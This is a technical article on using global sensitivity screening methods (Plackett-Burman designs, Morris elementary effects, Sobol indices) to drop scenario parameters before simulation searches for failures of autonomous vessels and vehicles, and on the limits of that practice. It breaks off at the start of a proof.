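# Using global sensitivity screening to leave scenario parameters out of a search for failures

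## Why testers drop scenario parameters before searching for failures

Global sensitivity screening is a preliminary study of a simulation model that takes relatively little computation. The analyst varies all the inputs across their full ranges, observes how the output changes, and sorts the inputs into those that matter and those that seem not to. Modellers use it to simplify large models and to decide which inputs deserve closer study. People who test autonomous vehicles, weapons and other controlled systems also use it to drop the inputs that seem not to matter before searching combinations of the rest for failures. This can make a search practical when it would otherwise take too much computation. It is harder to tell whether the smaller search supports any claim about the dropped inputs.

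Testers search for failures in simulation because real trials are slow and few. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*, a paper on self-steering ships, argues that real-life testing alone will not be enough for safe deployment. It says an automatic search should look for poor performance and eventually cover the possible scenarios well enough. Dropping scenario parameters helps the search find poor performance but makes it less certain that the search will cover enough scenarios.

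### An uncrewed vessel and a crossing boat

Consider a small uncrewed vessel that must hold its course across open water while a motorboat crosses its path. A simulator plays out the encounter, with the vessel's own software at the helm. Before each run the testers must choose some numbers:

- the speed of the boat
- the angle at which its course meets the vessel's
- the distance between the two at the start
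- the visibility
- the speed of the current
- the delay before the vessel's sensors report a new contact

Each of these six is a scenario parameter, or input. The full space is every combination of their values within the ranges the testers allow.

Each run also needs a score. Suppose the vessel must stay at least 50 metres from the boat. The performance margin is the closest distance in the run minus 50 metres, so a closest distance of 80 metres scores +30, and one of 35 metres scores −15, which is a failure. Closest distance is a traditional basis for judging collision risk, but Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov point out in *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation* that it gives a vessel directly off another's bow the same score as one at the same distance directly astern, where the danger is much smaller. The choice of margin therefore partly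 determines what counts as a failure, before testers assess which parameters matter.

Suppose the vessel fails whenever the boat is fast, visibility is poor and the sensor delay is long. The combinations that meet all three conditions form a failure region, which is a connected block in the six-dimensional space. There may be other failure regions elsewhere in the space, with different causes.

The edge of a failure region can be very sharp. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) simulate an underwater vehicle heading for a waypoint among obstacles. Shifting one coordinate of one obstacle between 0.80 and 0.79 is enough to change whether the vehicle collides or safely turns back. They call such an edge a performance boundary. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned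 Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017), an earlier article also from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a test problem with six parameters, the same number as the motorboat example. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres on a side, lie between an underwater vehicle and its goal, and the parameters are their east and north positions.

### How boundary mapping works

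Testers could scatter runs evenly over the space, but most of those runs would land deep inside passing or failing territory and tell them little. Boundary mapping puts the effort near the edge. In outline:

1. Run an initial set of scenarios spread across the space.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the margin at combinations nobody has run.
3. Choose the next runs where the model places the edge, or where its predictions are least certain.
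4. Add the new results, fit the model again, and repeat until the budget runs out or the estimated edge stops moving.

The model is often a Gaussian process, which predicts the margin for every untested combination and estimates how far off each prediction may be. The third step needs both, because a search that followed only steep changes in the predicted score would keep returning to edges it had already found, while one that followed only uncertainty would end up spreading its runs evenly. Mullins and colleagues combined the two in a single quantity with adjustable weights. According to Mullins's dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, naval test facilities use the group's software to find the conditions that trigger faults in underwater vehicles. Road vehicle testers use much the same loop. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation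 of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes a version that scores each run by a measure such as the time left before a collision, but it aims to find critical scenarios rather than trace the whole edge.

On a two-parameter test function with known, sharply defined edges, the adaptive search of Mullins and colleagues covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half the runs that an evenly spread sample needed. But the model can't refine the edge of a failure region until an early run gives some sign of that region, and only the exploratory part of the search can find it. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) compared several adaptive schemes on a sharply curved boundary and found that plain random sampling did best in the early stages. For boundaries known to be that complicated, it recommends making the initial sample larger and beginning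 to adapt later.

At the end of such a search, the testers may want to claim that there are no failures beyond those they found. A completeness claim states that a search has found every failure region, perhaps above a stated size, in a stated space. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) describes a method that comes close to using such a claim as a stopping rule. The method keeps running simulations of a ship's collision-avoidance system until one of them violates a requirement, or until it has covered the entire parameter space of the case to a chosen level of confidence. That confidence comes from the fitted model, so it is only as good as the model. The space includes only the parameters that the testers chose to vary, so a completeness claim does not cover other values of anything they held constant.

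### What each extra parameter costs

If testers try ten values of every parameter in every combination, three parameters need 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 runs, and six need 1,000,000. At one minute per run on a single machine, that takes about 17 hours for three parameters and about 1.9 years for six.

| Parameters | Runs at ten values each | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 hours |
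| 4 | 10,000 | 7 days |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10 weeks |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1.9 years |
| 9 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,900 years |

A thousand machines would finish the six-parameter grid in 17 hours, but adding three more parameters would raise that to 1.9 years. Each simulation may also take longer than a minute. Mullins and colleagues note in the 2017 article that a simulated mission can last several hours, and that some autonomy software cannot run faster than real time.

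Random effects multiply the number of runs needed again, because the same scenario may pass once and fail the next time, so it has to be repeated. For their study of noise, Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios in five parameters and ran each one ten times, for 400,000 runs in total. On a regular grid, 40,000 scenarios would cover only about eight values per parameter.

Real operating conditions involve far more than five or six quantities. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists ten weather factors alone, including humidity, sun angle and visibility, as well as terrain, background clutter, adversaries and friendly forces. It puts the number of possible combinations of conditions and scenarios in the billions to trillions. At ten values each, nine parameters give a billion combinations and twelve give a trillion.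 According to the guidebook, fast simulations on high-performance computers are expected to examine trillions of scenarios, so testing every combination may be feasible when a run takes almost no time, but not for an hours-long mission.

Adaptive search lowers these numbers without changing how they grow. When Mullins and colleagues went from a two-parameter test function to the three-parameter version, the number of cases they needed to cover the boundaries rose greatly. They concluded that their search still beat an evenly spread sample but could not solve the exponential problem. Fitting the model is a further difficulty, because the computing effort for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs. Ten times as many runs means about a thousand times as much work. For this reason, *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019),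 which used such a model to separate successful from unsuccessful driving scenarios, suggests that a large number of inputs might force testers to reduce the problem's dimension.

The bluntest way to shrink the search is to fix some parameters, which means holding each at one chosen value in all later runs. The remaining combinations make up the reduced space. If the testers of the uncrewed vessel fix three of their six parameters, the grid shrinks from a million runs to a thousand. They can choose which three to fix by screening, which takes far fewer runs than the search.

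### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the practice, when testers use it to support a completeness claim, goes like this:

1. A screening study finds that parameter *z* is unimportant.
2. The testers fix *z* at one value.
3. They search the reduced space thoroughly.
4. Therefore the full space has no failures other than those they have found.

**The move from step 2 to step 4 is the one in doubt.** Suppose *g*(*x*, *z*) is the margin, where *x* stands for all the parameters that the testers still vary, and *z*₀ is the value at which they fixed *z*. Even a perfect search in step 3 can only show whether *g*(*x*, *z*₀) is negative for each *x*, but the conclusion is about *g*(*x*, *z*) for each *x* and each *z*. To draw that conclusion, the testers also need to assume that no combination that passes at *z*₀ fails at some other value of *z*.

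The usual screening measures, which go back to Max Morris and Ilya Sobol, average a parameter's effect over the scenario space. The average can be small even though the effect is large at a few combinations of parameter values. A parameter that these measures rate as "unimportant" may therefore still matter in some scenarios, although in ordinary speech the word might well mean that it has little effect in any of them.

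Let *z* be visibility in the motorboat example, fixed at ten kilometres. In nearly all encounters the vessel's radar gives ample warning, and visibility changes the closest distance by a metre or two. But suppose the mast hides one narrow sector from the radar. When a fast boat approaches from that sector, the vessel depends on its camera, and if visibility is below 500 metres, the vessel turns too late. This is an interaction, because the effect of visibility depends on the boat's speed and angle. A search of the reduced space will never produce this collision, because every run has ten kilometres of visibility.

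Real systems have weaknesses that could behave in this way. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) stress-tests a ship's collision-avoidance system in traffic with two other ships. One known limitation is that the system cannot take account of several threatening ships at once, so it ranks them and responds in order of priority. The second ship's course would matter little when the first stays well clear, but could decide the outcome when both close in together.

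There is also direct evidence that leaving out parameters can hide failures, although it does not come from screening. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) simulated how four driver models would respond to vehicle movements recorded on German motorways, then repeated the simulations with simplified versions of those movements, each described by a handful of parameters. In one type of scenario, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower vehicle. Two of the driver models failed in between 21 and 94 of the 8,190 simulations of this type, depending on the criterion for failure. Most of those failures did not occur in a simplified version that held the other vehicles' speeds constant and made the lane change instantaneous. When the other car was cutting in, an instantaneous lane change generally produced many failures that the recorded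 movements did not.

This study shows that a reasonable-looking simplification can remove the rare failures and leave the common behaviour intact. Nobody had screened its parameters, so it gives no estimate of how often screening would pick the wrong ones. De Gelder and Op den Camp still accept that a simpler description may sometimes be preferable, partly because full coverage is easier to reach with fewer parameters. However, the parameters that make a search hard to finish may also be the ones needed to find the failure.

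### Three aims that call for different evidence

Much of the confusion over step 1 comes from the word "unimportant", which can serve three different aims.

One aim is to rank parameters. A team that can measure only some conditions accurately during sea trials wants to know which ones affect the margin most. Ranking the fourth most influential parameter fifth would do little harm.

Another reason to drop parameters is to simplify a model while keeping its typical error small. Suppose that fixing visibility makes the model predict a pass instead of a fail at 100 of the million combinations in the six-parameter grid. The simplified model is still right for 99.99% of combinations, which makes it excellent for planning routes or estimating average clearance.

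When testers want to rule out unseen failures, a single counterexample defeats their claim. The 100 wrong verdicts that hardly mattered for average prediction are now 100 failures that the testers have declared impossible. The appropriate measure is closer to what de Gelder and Op den Camp call recall, the share of the original failures that the simplified scenarios reproduce. If those 100 combinations were the only failures in the grid, the simplified model would have 99.99% accuracy and zero recall. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that recall alone might be enough for safety purposes, although using it alone would sometimes mean failing a safe system.

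## How screening designs, elementary effects and Sobol indices work

Screening methods range from designs that need a dozen runs to calculations that need tens of thousands. According to the statisticians Schonlau and Welch, the methods differ mainly in what they assume about how the output depends on the inputs, and stronger assumptions typically allow fewer runs.

One small function can illustrate most of them:

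*f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂·*x*₃

A fourth input, *x*₄, has no effect. The inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The inputs *x*₂ and *x*₃ interact, because raising *x*₂ changes nothing when *x*₃ is 0 and has its full effect when *x*₃ is 1. In a real study, *f* would be the performance margin, and the inputs would be scenario parameters with their allowed ranges rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

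### Two-level screening designs

The designs that need the fewest runs set each parameter to only two values, one low and one high. The main effect of a parameter is the average output over the runs where it is high, minus the average over the runs where it is low. Running every combination of low and high for 11 parameters would take 2¹¹ = 2,048 runs. A Plackett-Burman design, which dates from 1946, estimates all 11 main effects in 12 runs.

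The first run of the design sets the 11 parameters to + + − + + + − − − + −, where + means high and − means low. Each of the next ten runs is the previous run with its last sign moved to the front. The twelfth run sets every parameter low. Every parameter is then high in six runs and low in six, and any two parameters are both high in exactly three.

A study with four inputs uses only the first four columns. With low = 0 and high = 1, the example function gives:

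| Run | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₄ | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | + | 1 |
| 2 | − | + | + | − | 1 |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | 1 |
| 4 | − | + | − | + | 0 |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | 0 |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | 0 |
| 7 | + | − | − | − | 1 |
| 8 | + | + | − | − | 1 |
| 9 | + | + | + | − | 2 |
| 10 | − | + | + | + | 1 |
| 11 | + | − | + | + | 1 |
| 12 | − | − | − | − | 0 |

The outputs of the six runs with *x*₁ high add up to 7 and those of the six with it low add up to 2, so its estimated main effect is 7/6 − 2/6 = 0.83, while the correct value is 1. The estimates for *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 0.5, which is correct. The estimate for *x*₄ is 4/6 − 5/6 = −0.17, although *x*₄ has no effect.

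This function has no random noise, so the errors must come from the design. Two of the runs with *x*₄ low have *x*₂ and *x*₃ both high, but only one of the runs with *x*₄ high does. Part of the interaction between *x*₂ and *x*₃ therefore shows up as an effect of *x*₄. According to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015), the estimate of each main effect in the 12-run design also contains plus or minus one third of every two-way interaction that does not involve that parameter. With 11 parameters, there are 45 such interactions for each main effect. They can make an inert parameter look active or cancel out a real effect.

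The design therefore works best when only a few parameters matter. It also depends on strong effect heredity, which means that important interactions occur only between parameters with large main effects. Woods and Lewis report evidence, particularly from industrial experiments, that this condition can fail. A two-level design of this sort may miss a parameter that matters only in combination with another.

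Testing only two values of a parameter can also hide its effect. Suppose the motorboat in the earlier example is most dangerous when it crosses at a right angle, and much less so at 30 or 150 degrees. A design that tries only 30 and 150 may find no effect of angle. For this reason, a slide presentation by Azzini, Mara and Rosati (2022), *On performing screening analysis with the Innovative Algorithm*, lists Plackett-Burman as a method for outputs that are additive (free of interactions) and monotonic (raising a parameter always pushes the output in the same direction).

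Newer designs relax some of this with modestly more runs. A definitive screening design uses three values per parameter and needs as few as 2*k* + 1 runs for *k* parameters. One run sets every parameter to its middle value. The rest come in pairs, and the second run of each pair swaps the highs and lows of the first. A two-way interaction contributes the same amount to both runs, since reversing two signs leaves their product unchanged, so it cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. These differences therefore give estimates of the main effects that are free of two-way interactions, and the middle values can reveal curvature. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, call these designs a nice starting point for analysts who can't do many runs.

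### Testing parameters in groups

With hundreds of parameters, even one run for each may be too many. Group screening changes several parameters together and tests a group's members further only if the output changes. The idea began with medical testing, where laboratories pooled blood samples and tested individuals only when the pool was positive.

Sequential bifurcation repeats this by halving. Suppose there are eight parameters, and only the sixth matters, raising the output from 0 to 10 when it is high. The analyst doesn't know this and proceeds as follows:

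1. Run everything low (output 0) and everything high (output 10). Something matters.
2. Run the first four high and the rest low. The output is 0, so drop the first four.
3. Run the first six high. The output is 10, so the cause is the fifth or the sixth, and the last two can go.
4. Run the first five high. The output is 0, so the cause is the sixth.

That took five runs for eight parameters. With 1,024 parameters, only one of them active, the same procedure would take 12 runs. In practice, the analyst sets a threshold and splits a group only when the change exceeds it.

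The saving depends on knowing the direction of every effect in advance, because each parameter's "high" setting must be the one that raises the output. If the second parameter raised the output by 10 and the third lowered it by 10, the output would not change in step 2 and the analyst would discard both. Woods and Lewis think prior knowledge often makes it reasonable to assume that effects in numerical models share a sign. For the uncrewed vessel, testers could probably say that a longer sensor delay and poorer visibility reduce the margin, but they could hardly say in which direction the angle of approach changes it.

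Interactions between parameters can also distort the group effects in sequential bifurcation. A version with mirror-image runs prevents this for two-way interactions. If it selects different parameters from the ordinary version, interactions are probably present. The mirror-image version can still miss a parameter that acts only through interactions.

Azzini and colleagues do not need to know the signs of the effects, because they split groups according to Sobol indices (explained below), which cannot be negative and so cannot cancel. Their method takes more runs, however. On a standard test function with 20 inputs, ten of them important, it needs 22 to 40 runs for each unit of sample size, and they recommend sample sizes of 8 to 12. The total is therefore about 180 to 480 runs, depending largely on how the important inputs are ordered.

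### The Morris method

Morris (1991) proposed a method that avoids most of these assumptions in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. According to Morris, it doesn't assume that only a few inputs are important, that outputs are monotonic, or that a simple polynomial approximates the model well.

The basic quantity is the elementary effect, which is the change in output when one parameter moves by a set step, divided by that step. The procedure for *k* parameters is:

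1. Rescale each parameter to run from 0 to 1, and allow it *p* equally spaced levels. With four levels these are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
2. Choose the step. The usual choice is *p* / [2(*p* − 1)] with *p* even, which gives 2/3 for four levels.
3. Pick a random point on this grid and run the simulation there.
4. Pick a parameter at random, move it up or down by one step, whichever keeps it in range, and run again.
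5. Leave that parameter where it is, move another, and continue until each has moved once.
6. Repeat from a new random starting point until there are *r* such trajectories.

A trajectory has *k* + 1 runs and yields one elementary effect for each of the *k* parameters, so a study with *r* trajectories takes *r*(*k* + 1) runs. Each run in a trajectory except the first and last is compared with both the run before it and the run after it. For the uncrewed vessel's six parameters, ten trajectories take 70 runs, compared with 120 if every comparison had its own pair of runs. At a minute per run, they take a little over an hour.

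Here is one possible trajectory for the example function:

| Run | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₄ | *f* | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 for *x*₂ |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 for *x*₁ |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5/3 | 1 for *x*₃ |
| 5 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 0 for *x*₄ |

In run 2 the output rises by 2/9, and dividing by the step of 2/3 gives an elementary effect of 1/3 for *x*₂. This effect varies between trajectories because it always equals the current value of *x*₃, and the effect of *x*₃ likewise equals the current value of *x*₂. The effect of *x*₁ is always 1, and that of *x*₄ is always 0.

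The analyst then summarises the *r* elementary effects of each parameter by their mean (μ), the mean of their absolute values (μ*) and their standard deviation (σ), which measures how much they vary from place to place. With many trajectories on the four-level grid, the values approach:

| Input | μ | μ* | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| *x*₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
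| *x*₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Morris proposed only the mean and the standard deviation, but positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean. Suppose the last part of the function were (*x*₂ − ½)(*x*₃ − ½) instead of *x*₂·*x*₃. The elementary effect of *x*₂ would then be *x*₃ − ½, which is −1/2, −1/6, 1/6 or 1/2 depending on the level of *x*₃. These average to zero, although *x*₂ affects the output almost everywhere. The mean of their absolute values is 1/3.

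*An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) introduced μ*, the mean of the absolute elementary effects, because positive and negative effects can cancel in the ordinary mean, μ. Before that, an analyst had to spot an input with cancelling effects by its low mean and considerable standard deviation. Taking absolute values loses the direction of the effect, but comparing μ with μ* recovers it without further runs. If both are large, the parameter moves the output in the same direction throughout the space. If μ is small and μ* is large, the direction depends on where in the space the test is.

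The usual plot has μ* on the horizontal axis and σ on the vertical axis, with one point for each parameter. Parameters near the origin are candidates for fixing. Parameters far to the right and close to the horizontal axis, like *x*₁, have strong, nearly linear effects. Those far to the right and high up, like *x*₂ and *x*₃, have effects that vary across the space. The plot doesn't show whether that variation comes from an interaction or from a curved response to the parameter alone.

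Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, apply the method to a simplified model of a river that floods when it rises above a dyke. The model has eight inputs, so five trajectories took 45 runs. Five inputs influenced the height of the overflow, all with σ far below μ*, so the response was close to linear and free of interactions. When the output was the cost of the dyke and any flooding, σ for the main inputs was about as large as their mean effects. The length of the river stretch, its width and its upstream level had no visible influence on either output, so Iooss and Lemaître fixed all three at their most likely values for the rest of the analysis.

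However, the result depends heavily on the ranges. The river's width varied only between 295 and 305 metres, and its length between 4,990 and 5,010. Width seems unimportant only because it barely varied; in the formula, halving it would raise the water height by about half. Likewise, a study that varied visibility between five and ten kilometres could find that it has little effect on the uncrewed vessel, but that result would not apply to fog.

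A raw elementary effect for visibility in metres is not comparable with one for sensor delay in seconds, so step 1 rescales every input. In *morris {sensitivity}*, the documentation for a Morris program in the statistical language R, Pujol highly recommends turning on the scaling option so that users don't misread inputs of different magnitudes.

Recommendations for the number of trajectories vary. Morris used three or four, Iooss and Lemaître cite a range of 4 to 10, and Campolongo and colleagues describe 10 to 50 as typical. Because random trajectories may bunch together, Campolongo and colleagues suggest generating 500 to 1,000 and running the model on only the ten or so that lie farthest apart, which improves coverage without adding simulations.

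Adding trajectories does not remove the limits set by the grid. With four levels, no run uses a value between 1/3 and 2/3 of a parameter's range. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, add that the step is comparable to the whole range, so the method can't correctly account for effects much narrower than the step.

### Sobol indices

A Morris plot sorts parameters but doesn't show what share of the variation in the output each one accounts for. Sobol indices give that share, with variation measured by the variance, which is the average squared distance of the output from its mean.

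The method splits the function into a constant, a term for each input alone, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a term for all the inputs together. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, requires each term to average to zero over any of the inputs it contains. This condition makes the split unique and ensures that the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the whole function.

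For the example function the split is:

*f* = 0.75 + (*x*₁ − ½) + ½(*x*₂ − ½) + ½(*x*₃ − ½) + (*x*₂ − ½)(*x*₃ − ½)

The constant 0.75 is the mean output. Since *x*₂ multiplies *x*₃, whose average is ½, raising *x*₂ has half a unit of effect on average, and the last term holds whatever this average leaves out. An input that is uniform on [0,1] has a variance of 1/12, which gives the following:

| Term | Variance | Share of total |
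|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ alone | 12/144 | 0.632 |
| *x*₂ alone | 3/144 | 0.158 |
| *x*₃ alone | 3/144 | 0.158 |
| *x*₂ and *x*₃ together | 1/144 | 0.053 |
| Whole function | 19/144 | 1 |

The first-order index of an input is the share of output variance that the input explains on its own. Its total index adds the share from every interaction that involves it. *x*₂ and *x*₃ each have a first-order index of 0.158 and a total index of 4/19, or 0.211. Both indices are 0.632 for *x*₁, which takes part in no interaction, and zero for *x*₄. The total indices add up to more than 1 because those of *x*₂ and *x*₃ both include the interaction between them.

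With six parameters there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 shares, so analysts usually compute only the first-order and total indices. A parameter's first-order index is the share of variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the parameter's true value, so it is useful for deciding what to measure more accurately. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if every other parameter were known. It is the right one for deciding which parameters to fix, because Sobol′ proved that it determines the average squared error that fixing a parameter introduces.

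First-order indices can miss parameters that act through interactions. In the variant with (*x*₂ − ½)(*x*₃ − ½), the first-order index of *x*₂ is exactly zero, while its total index is 1/13, or 0.077. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would drop both *x*₂ and *x*₃ and lose their interaction.

For a real simulator there is no formula to split, so analysts estimate the indices by sampling in pairs:

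1. Draw two complete scenarios at random, A and B, and run both.
2. For each parameter *i*, copy A but take the value of parameter *i* from B. Run this hybrid scenario.
3. Repeat with new pairs until there are *N* of them.
4. To estimate the total index of parameter *i*, take the difference between the outputs of A and its hybrid, square it, average over all pairs, and divide by twice the variance of the output.
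5. To estimate the first-order index, subtract the output of A from that of the hybrid, multiply by the output of B, average over all pairs, and divide by the variance.

In step 4 only parameter *i* differs between the two runs, so any change in output must involve it, alone or through an interaction. In step 5 the hybrid and B share only parameter *i*, so if their outputs tend to rise and fall together, that parameter must be the cause.

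The example function gives 0.6 at A = (0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3). Replacing *x*₂ with its value from B = (0.6, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7) gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92, and half the squared difference is 0.051. Over many pairs this quantity averages 0.028, and dividing that average by the output's variance of 0.132 gives *x*₂'s total index of 0.211. Replacing *x*₄ never changes the output, so its total index is exactly zero.

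Each pair needs a run for A, a run for B and one for each of the *k* hybrids, so the study takes *N*(*k* + 2) runs. With 1,000 pairs, the six parameters of the uncrewed vessel need 8,000 runs, or about five and a half days at a minute each. That may be too few. Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating one input's index to within 10% can take about 10,000 runs, although using points spread more evenly than random ones can sometimes cut this by a factor of ten.

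Fitting a statistical model to a moderate number of runs and computing the indices from that model requires fewer simulator runs. Francom and Nachtsheim tried this on a ten-input simulator of the strength of metals under stress. Indices from a statistical model fitted to 1,000 runs matched those from two million runs of the simulator. Methods that computed the indices directly from about 1,000 runs were either unreliable or left wide uncertainty. The accuracy of this approach depends on how well the fitted model reproduces the simulator, and a simulator whose output jumps from a safe pass to a collision is much harder to fit than a smooth one.

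In the same study, the sixth input explained about 70% of the variance on its own, the third about 10% and the seventh about 5%. A Morris study with four trajectories, or 44 runs, picked out the same three, and so did a definitive screening design with 25 runs. Both methods therefore did well at finding this model's strongest inputs with few runs. But testers who want to drop parameters need to identify the weakest inputs, whose effects are small and hard to tell apart.

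### Derivative-based measures

The Morris method and the Sobol total index both change one parameter while holding the others fixed, then average the result over many points in the parameter space. Morris uses a fixed step and averages the absolute change, while the total index uses a random step and averages the squared change. *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties* (Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni, 2009) uses this similarity to build a single design that screens inputs at small sample sizes and gives accurate variance-based indices at larger ones.

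Derivative-based measures link elementary effects to Sobol indices more formally. As the Morris step shrinks towards zero, the elementary effect becomes the slope of the output with respect to the parameter being varied. The most useful of these measures is the average of the squared slope over the whole parameter space. In the example it is 1 for *x*₁, 1/3 for both *x*₂ and *x*₃, and 0 for *x*₄. Kucherenko and Iooss describe it as a generalisation of the Morris method that puts an upper limit on the total Sobol index, usually with much less computation than estimating the index itself.

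Francom and Nachtsheim computed such upper limits for the metal model from 200 runs and used them to correctly identify two inputs that contribute nothing. For the strongest input, the limit was as high as 1.6, which is uninformative because a total index cannot exceed 1. The measure is therefore better suited to ruling out inputs than to ranking them.

The computation required normally grows with the number of parameters. If the simulator's code supports reverse-mode differentiation, however, finding all the slopes at a point takes at most about four to six times as much computation as one ordinary run. Many test simulators don't support it because the vehicle's software is a sealed component. The theory also assumes an output with well-defined slopes. For the underwater vehicle of Mullins and colleagues, the output had no useful slope at the sharp boundary between turning back and colliding.

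### Deciding which parameters to drop

None of these methods decides by itself which parameters to drop. They produce a list of numbers, and someone has to draw a line.

A common rule is to fix every parameter whose total index is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the example, this removes only *x*₄. The right threshold is far from obvious, though. In a demonstration with eight inputs, Sobol′ calls six unimportant, each with a first-order index of 0.021, but a threshold of 0.01 would keep all six. Woods and Lewis applied thresholds of 5% and 1% to a simpler index from a two-level design, and the 1% threshold caught influential inputs that the 5% threshold missed.

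An index is also a share of the output variance, so it depends on everything else that varies. If *x*₁ in the example ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the total index of *x*₂ would fall from 0.211 to 0.003. An analyst using the 0.01 rule would then drop *x*₂, although it could still change the output by as much as before. In a ship study, a parameter with a very large effect on closest distance, such as the starting separation, could push several others below the threshold in the same way. It would be safer to convert the index back into metres of margin before deciding whether to drop a parameter.

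Analysts using the Morris method often choose the active inputs by eye, looking for a gap between a cluster of points near the origin and the rest. Woods and Lewis did this in their comparison. The approach is quick and works when the gap is wide, but when the points trail off gradually, two analysts may well choose different cutoffs.

Another approach is to add a dummy input, which the simulator never uses, and keep only the parameters that score clearly higher than it does. Woods and Lewis describe a version of this for Gaussian process models. The analyst gives the dummy random values, fits the model, records how strongly the output appears to depend on the dummy, and repeats with fresh values. In their comparison, they did this 1,000 times and counted a real input as active if its score exceeded the 90th percentile of the dummy scores.

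A dummy parameter is useful only when the estimates contain some error. In the Plackett-Burman table above, *x*₄ is in effect a dummy, and its score of −0.17 gives a rough idea of how far interactions can distort the other estimates. In a Morris study of a simulator that always gives the same output for the same scenario, the dummy's elementary effects are all zero, so they provide no useful threshold. If the simulator includes random waves or sensor noise, the dummy's scores show how large an effect can arise by chance.

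Statistical tests are a more formal way to choose which parameters to keep. *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* describes a version of the Morris method that holds the false discovery rate, the share of selected parameters that are inert, at a level chosen in advance. This limits the effort analysts waste on inert parameters, but not the number of active parameters they drop. Woods and Lewis note that practitioners often consider missing an active parameter the more serious mistake, because nobody investigates it further.

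## What a zero or small sensitivity index proves

Screening gives the testers a list of parameters to drop, most with small indices and perhaps a few with indices of zero. What they can conclude depends on which index they computed and whether it is small or exactly zero. As before, *g*(*x*, *z*) is the performance margin, and the testers vary *x* and fix *z* at *z*₀. Here *z* may also be a group of parameters.

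### A total index of exactly zero

The total index of *z* is proportional to the average squared change in the margin when only *z* takes a new value. Squares cannot be negative, so the average is zero only if the change is zero almost everywhere, which means the margin does not depend on *z*. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) states that the total index is zero if and only if the model does not include the input.

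The words "almost everywhere" allow exceptions. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, count a function as independent of an input even if the input changes the output on a set of zero probability. For uniform inputs, such a set has no volume, like a sheet of no thickness inside a block. Suppose the vessel's software divides by the speed of the current and crashes when the speed is exactly zero. Scenarios with exactly zero current fill no volume, so this fault adds nothing to the index.

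Such exceptions can occur only if the margin jumps. If it changes continuously, a difference at one combination extends to a surrounding region with nonzero volume, so an exactly zero total index rules out any effect of *z* anywhere in the space. If the margin can jump, the testers should also try special values separately, such as zero and the ends of the range.

An *estimated* index of zero is much weaker evidence. The chance that *N* independent random runs all miss an event of probability *r* is exactly (1 − *r*)^*N*. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) applies this formula to acceptance tests of simulation programs. If a new value of visibility changes the margin in one in a thousand pairs of runs, a study with 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of seeing no change and wrongly estimating the index as exactly zero.

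A first-order index of zero does not show independence even when it is exact, as the product (*x*₂ − ½)(*x*₃ − ½) showed earlier. Plischke and Borgonovo, in *What about totals?*, give a numerical case with the Ishigami function, a standard test problem:

*f* = sin *x*₁ + 7 sin² *x*₂ + 0.1 *x*₃⁴ sin *x*₁

The third input only scales sin *x*₁, which is positive as often as negative, so the input's effect averages out. Four methods gave it a first-order index between −0.004 and 0.009, and gave similar values for a dummy input. But the total index was 0.25 for the third input and zero for the dummy.

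### The average error from fixing a parameter

Most parameters that testers drop have a small but nonzero total index. In *Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis*, Sobol', Tarantola and colleagues (2007) analyzed the error from fixing such a parameter *z* at a value *z*₀. They defined the error as the average squared difference between *g*(*x*, *z*) and *g*(*x*, *z*₀), divided by the variance *V*. This error is never less than *T*, the total index of *z*. If the testers choose *z*₀ at random, the error averages exactly 2*T*, and the probability that it is below 3*T* is at least one half.

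The proof is short:

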